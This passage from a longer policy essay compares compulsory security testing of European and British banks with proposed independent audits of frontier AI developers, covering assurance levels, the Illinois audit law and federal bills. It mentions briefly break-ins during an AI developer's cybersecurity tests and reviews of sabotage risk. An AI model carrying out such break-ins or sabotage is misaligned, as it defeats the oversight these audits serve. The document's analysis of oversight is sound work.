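By April 2023, institutions across the EU had completed over 100 TIBER tests, according to the ECB's *More than 100 TIBER tests conducted* (2023). Britain publishes more about its test results. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments without naming the firms. Testers exploited unpatched software, weak passwords, excessive access rights and poorly adjusted monitoring. Some staff kept passwords in spreadsheets, and some helpdesks did little to check who was calling.

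The firms had also rated their own ability to gather and use information about threats, and on average their ratings were above target in every area. They rated themselves highest on day-to-day intelligence work, which includes detecting threats, yet the testers found gaps in detection. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the ratings don't measure a firm's defences as a whole. But they suggest why a regulator would want to watch an attack rather than rely on a questionnaire.

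Such findings are good evidence that CBEST has not become an empty exercise after more than a decade, but they are less encouraging about security. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) had already said that its findings "again" showed the importance of basic precautions. Either tested firms are failing to fix these problems or testers are finding them at different firms each year. Readers can't tell which, because the summaries don't follow the same firms from one test to the next.

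The summaries also don't show whether testing reduces successful attacks. The Bank of England calls CBEST "highly effective". A Danish official quoted in Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a summary of a March seminar, said TIBER tests had improved security across the financial sector. Both opinions come from authorities involved in such programmes. Comparing tested and untested banks would be difficult because regulators select the largest institutions for testing, and these also attract the most capable attackers.

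Authorities could provide better evidence by reporting, without naming banks, whether testers reached fewer of their goals in a repeat test and whether defenders noticed them sooner. Harder scenarios in the later test would complicate the comparison, but it would still be more informative than a yearly list of common weaknesses.

### Costs and limits

The ECB treats three years as the normal interval between tests because of the cost and staff required, though it gives no figures. A 12-week attack every three years covers about 8% of the time, and a bank can change its systems considerably before the next test. An industry speaker at the seminar said that attacks that once took weeks to prepare now take days, partly because criminals use AI.

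Testing live systems can interrupt services or damage data, so banks need experienced testers and a plan for restoring their systems. Experienced testers may be hard to find. In exceptional circumstances, such as when no qualified firm is available, the European Commission allows banks to hire testers who don't meet all the requirements, as long as the banks take steps to reduce the extra risk.

The test is also unsuitable for many institutions. De Nederlandsche Bank and Deutsche Bundesbank's *When Will My Entity Learn the Most from a TIBER Test?* advises that a firm needs basic security before it can benefit. Otherwise, it would pay experts to find problems that a much cheaper check could have found. In 2024, Britain introduced a related scheme, STAR-FS, to bring this kind of testing to a wider range of firms.

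Detailed test results stay confidential because a published list of a bank's weaknesses would help criminals. Customers and investors therefore can't compare banks' results, and outside researchers can't easily check whether the tests are getting better or worse.

### Could the same decline happen again?

Several speakers at the 2026 seminar warned against treating the Act as a "tick-the-box" exercise. They were discussing the whole Act, which also covers incident reporting and technology suppliers. They didn't report that any test had become a formality.

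A shortage of testers is a more specific danger. Officials had notified around 80 banking groups by the time of the seminar. Testing each group once every three years would require about 27 tests a year. The EU averaged roughly 20 a year in the five years after TIBER-EU began, and the new total will also include tests of insurers, stock exchanges and payment companies. Joint tests may reduce the number, but banks could still come to rely on the exception that allows less qualified testers.

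The law also weakens the separation that the Dutch considered important. The ECB now supervises the largest banks and is responsible for their tests, and supervisors receive the repair plans. The European Commission encourages authorities to keep test managers out of a bank's supervision while its test is under way, but doesn't require it. A bank that fears its supervisor's reaction may look for a less demanding test. CBEST is some evidence against this concern, because supervisors have run it from the beginning and its testers still find serious weaknesses.

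The EU's mandate also differs from the card rules that critics blamed for cheap penetration tests. The mandate sets the minimum length of the attack, the number of scenarios and the testers' experience, and it lets an official reject a poor test. A bank can still do only the minimum, but that minimum includes most of what made the voluntary tests demanding.

It is too early to judge the results. The detailed rules took effect in July 2025, so a bank notified that month could still have been writing its repair plan in September 2026. The attestations will let authorities detect one kind of decline, because each must record how many days the attack lasted, which planned functions went untested and whether the testers met the required standards.

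## Independent audits of AI developers

An official follows each compulsory security test of a European bank from start to finish and can refuse to certify the test. Nobody yet does the same for an AI developer's safety work, but outside auditors may soon do part of it. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

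The design of these audits is unsettled. The Chinese news report *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (IT之家, 2026) says that the companies have until the end of January 2027 to write their internal control standards, and that nobody has fully defined the "key areas" those controls must monitor. The deadline for hiring an auditor is a month before the deadline for finishing the standards that the auditor would presumably check. The accord is also nonbinding, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

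### What an audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) contains the most detailed design for independent audits. Auditors would use non-public information to check a developer's claims about safety and security, and would compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and harms that develop as people use AI, such as emotional dependence.

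The auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can give a misleading picture of its developer. For example, a company might protect its public chatbot well but let staff use an internal model with fewer restrictions, or store the chatbot's model weights carelessly. Auditors would also look at how the company makes decisions and how it uses its computing hardware. A large amount of unexplained computing could point to an undisclosed training run.

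Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations, including METR and UL Solutions, that could carry out such audits. They know the work well, but they also have a stake in demand for it.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far to trust an auditor's conclusion. The table shortens their examples and includes their January 2026 estimates of when each level would be possible.

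| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; remote access to one system and some internal information | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system can reliably help with new cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; hidden models; any deliberate concealment | Now |
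| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access, internal records, interviews across the company | Repeating the company's tests gave the same results, and it followed its release rule | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; access to all models, records and staff | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
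| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident records | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. In January, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, and their dates for these two levels assume heavy investment. They envisioned AAL-4 for demanding uses such as checking whether the United States and China were keeping an agreement on AI safety.

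AAL-1 gives little protection against a dishonest company, because the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. Brundage and colleagues admit that some other professions wouldn't call such a review an audit. The public may not distinguish it from a stricter audit, just as many people take "red-teamed" as a guarantee.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the highest levels. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue.

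### Safeguards against checkbox auditing

Brundage and colleagues recognise that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". To prevent this, they propose letting auditors choose their own methods and widen an investigation when they find something unexpected. Auditors would also write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. OpenAI published no such criteria for its biology tests of o3.

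The company could correct factual errors in a draft report, but the auditor would keep a record of the company's objections. The company could not train its models on the auditor's test questions. The auditor's conclusion would lapse if the company made a material change to the model or its safeguards. That rule might have helped in the dispute over Google's Deep Think update, but Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no agreed threshold for a material change.

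All these rules apply to the auditor as much as to the company, so someone has to make sure that auditors follow them.

### An auditor of auditors

The American accounting profession faced the same problem after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had hidden its debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board, a private nonprofit under government supervision, sets standards for firms that audit listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them.

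Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI audits. A government would approve its standards, but the body could pay more than government salaries to attract experts. It could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. It might also ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access as the first, much as engineering colleges repeated pollution readings in the Gujarat experiment.

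Some evidence suggests that the accounting board's inspections improve audits. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign firms that audited companies listed in the United States. He compared firms the board could inspect with firms whose governments kept its inspectors out. The firms open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that admit the inspectors may differ in other ways from those that don't, but the results suggest that auditors are stricter when someone may check their work.

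However, inspections have not made good audits routine. In about 46% of the audits the board's inspectors reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because the inspectors deliberately select many risky ones. Brundage and colleagues add that conflicts of interest persist and that the public still tends to believe a clean audit rules out fraud.

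The accounting model may also be harder to apply to AI. Accounting inspectors can check whether an auditor applied detailed rules that thousands of companies share, but there are few AI developers and they have no comparable rules.

### The Illinois law

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Advocates had wanted similar clauses in New York and California, but legislators left them out of both final laws (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

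The audit requirement covers large developers, defined by the same thresholds for computing power and annual revenue as in California. From January 1, 2028, each must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have shown that it can do the work, and must have employed or contracted with experts in frontier model safety.

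The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes. But the company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on company premises, and can restrict copying and even note-taking.

The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor has to sign the report. According to Brundage and colleagues, this requirement has improved audits of company accounts.

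Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

The company sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If officials ask to see the report, the company may still apply its redactions. Another clause exempts unredacted copies held by officials from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to have some, but the Act doesn't give officials a clear right to demand one. An Attorney General deciding whether to sue may therefore be unable to read the most important passages.

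Only the Attorney General can bring a case under the Act. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company can be liable for skipping the audit or for breaking its own framework, so a critical report could become evidence against it. The Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor.

The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have such standards, but Brundage and colleagues found no accepted criteria for frontier AI that are detailed enough to use. The closest is AEF-1, a first standard for outside AI evaluations, which covers matters such as disclosing conflicts of interest and keeping payment independent of results but doesn't specify how safe a model has to be.

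### Federal proposals

Members of Congress have proposed going further. Under *The Great American AI Act*, a June 2026 draft from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, auditors would check whether a company followed the law and whether its safety framework was adequate. Only federally licensed "independent verification organisations" could do this work. In the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of the nonprofit Fathom says that the group devised this model and that states from California to Connecticut are considering or testing it.

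The FRONTIER Act, which developed from that draft, divides companies into tiers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the July version would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier to assess their safety work continuously. If the verifier decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

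Under this version, a company would face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the reporting, audit or verification rules, and up to $10 million for defying an emergency order. At the lower rate, a year-long violation could cost $365 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. OpenAI has endorsed the plan, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

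The verifier would have to judge whether a company had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This standard is lenient for a valuable product. If a model could plausibly speed up medical research, a verifier might accept a considerable chance of disaster.

*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, an opinion article (Germer, 2026), welcomed the bill but argued that oversight starts too late unless companies keep records as events happen and a truly independent party verifies them. The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests support the point about records. Anthropic could reconstruct the break-ins months later only because it had kept transcripts.

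*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three main proposals before Congress by December 2026. The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act rely on independent verifiers. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden Illinois's audit rules, but none of the current bills would override stronger state laws.

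### How the designs compare

| Feature | Brundage and colleagues | Illinois | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The company at first, under standard contract terms | The company | The company; the largest must choose a licensed verifier |
| Who pays | Someone other than the company from AAL-3 upwards | The company | Not settled in the summary |
| Checks on the audit | Oversight body, possibly with repeat audits | None required | Federal oversight of verifiers; a yearly report to Congress on their independence |
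| Access | Increases with the assurance level | Whatever is reasonably necessary, under the company's security rules | For verifiers, unredacted material at any time |
| Sanctions for auditors | Fines, loss of accreditation | None | A ban on misrepresentation by verifiers |
| Who writes the standard | Oversight body, alongside laws and company policies | Mostly the company | The company, above a federal minimum |

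Illinois has adopted the audit features that burden companies least. Its rule against result-based fees stops a company from paying extra for a clean report, but not from hiring a different auditor the next year if the report is critical. In Gujarat, auditors competed for business under similar conditions, and false pollution readings were common. AI auditors may care more about their reputations because far more people will read their reports. But without a repeat audit, readers will struggle to tell a lenient report from an accurate one.

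Brundage and colleagues also left the company in charge of payment at the two lower levels, the only ones they expected to be possible in 2026. They called for urgent research on alternatives and for progress by the end of that year.

### Auditing a company against its own promises

The most serious objection to the Illinois audit is that it may certify very little, because state laws mostly leave each company to decide how strict its safety policy is. Suppose a company promises "appropriate" safeguards for a model that can attack well-defended computer systems. The auditor could honestly report that the company kept its promise, and the public still wouldn't know whether the safeguards were strong enough.

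Audits may even encourage companies to make vaguer promises. A company that commits to running a particular test before every release risks a published finding that it skipped the test, a risk it can almost entirely avoid by promising only to use its judgement. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep many of their more specific commitments in voluntary policies, separate from their legal frameworks.

Illinois partly closes that gap. Auditors must check compliance with the Act's entire section on frameworks, which also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore examine whether a company was telling the truth about its voluntary policy, but not whether the policy was good.

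Supporters can reply, as Brundage and colleagues argue, that even a limited audit is better evidence than a company's assessment of itself. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an auditor with access to OpenAI's internal tests could have given an independent opinion on whether the company had followed its framework. With yearly audits, that opinion might have come months after the release, but the public still doesn't have one.

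This reply is convincing when a company breaks its own policy, because an auditor can find violations that outsiders can't see. It doesn't help much when the company follows a weak policy. To address this, the federal drafts ask verifiers to judge whether policies are adequate, but verifiers would need a reliable way to do that. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend, and that experts disagree about the main risks. Early assessments of adequacy may therefore be little more than informed opinions, though they would still be an improvement if independent auditors published their reasoning, as METR did when it disagreed with Anthropic about automated research.

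### Pilots and the supply of auditors

Brundage and colleagues counted METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR continued this work with reviews in 2026. Its investigation of the four break-ins uses internal transcripts and interviews with staff. That access is closer to what is expected at AAL-2, though the investigation covers particular incidents and not the whole company. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also tested secure hardware that lets an evaluator and a developer work together without revealing secrets to each other, but only on small systems that the public doesn't use.

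Most outside evaluators had much less access at the end of 2025. They could use a model only as ordinary customers do, and they rarely examined how a company was run.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how many people are qualified to audit a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues describe the pool as small, and want funders to pay for public reports on its size and quality at least every three months. Many of these experts own shares in AI companies. Excluding them all could leave too few auditors, so Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else to disclose theirs. They also suggest training academic researchers, and having large accounting or security firms work with AI specialists.

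Auditors also have very few potential clients. A common rule of thumb in other fields is that an auditor's independence is at risk when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. If one firm audited all six companies in the White House accord for equal fees and had no other business, each would provide about 17%. Auditors might refuse the riskiest work, because a lawsuit over a critical report could ruin a small firm. Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice.

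Illinois gave the field about a year and a half to prepare for its first compulsory audits. The White House deadline came less than a month after officials and the companies agreed on it, so the companies will have to choose from existing auditors. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with a large accounting firm and deciding later what to show it.
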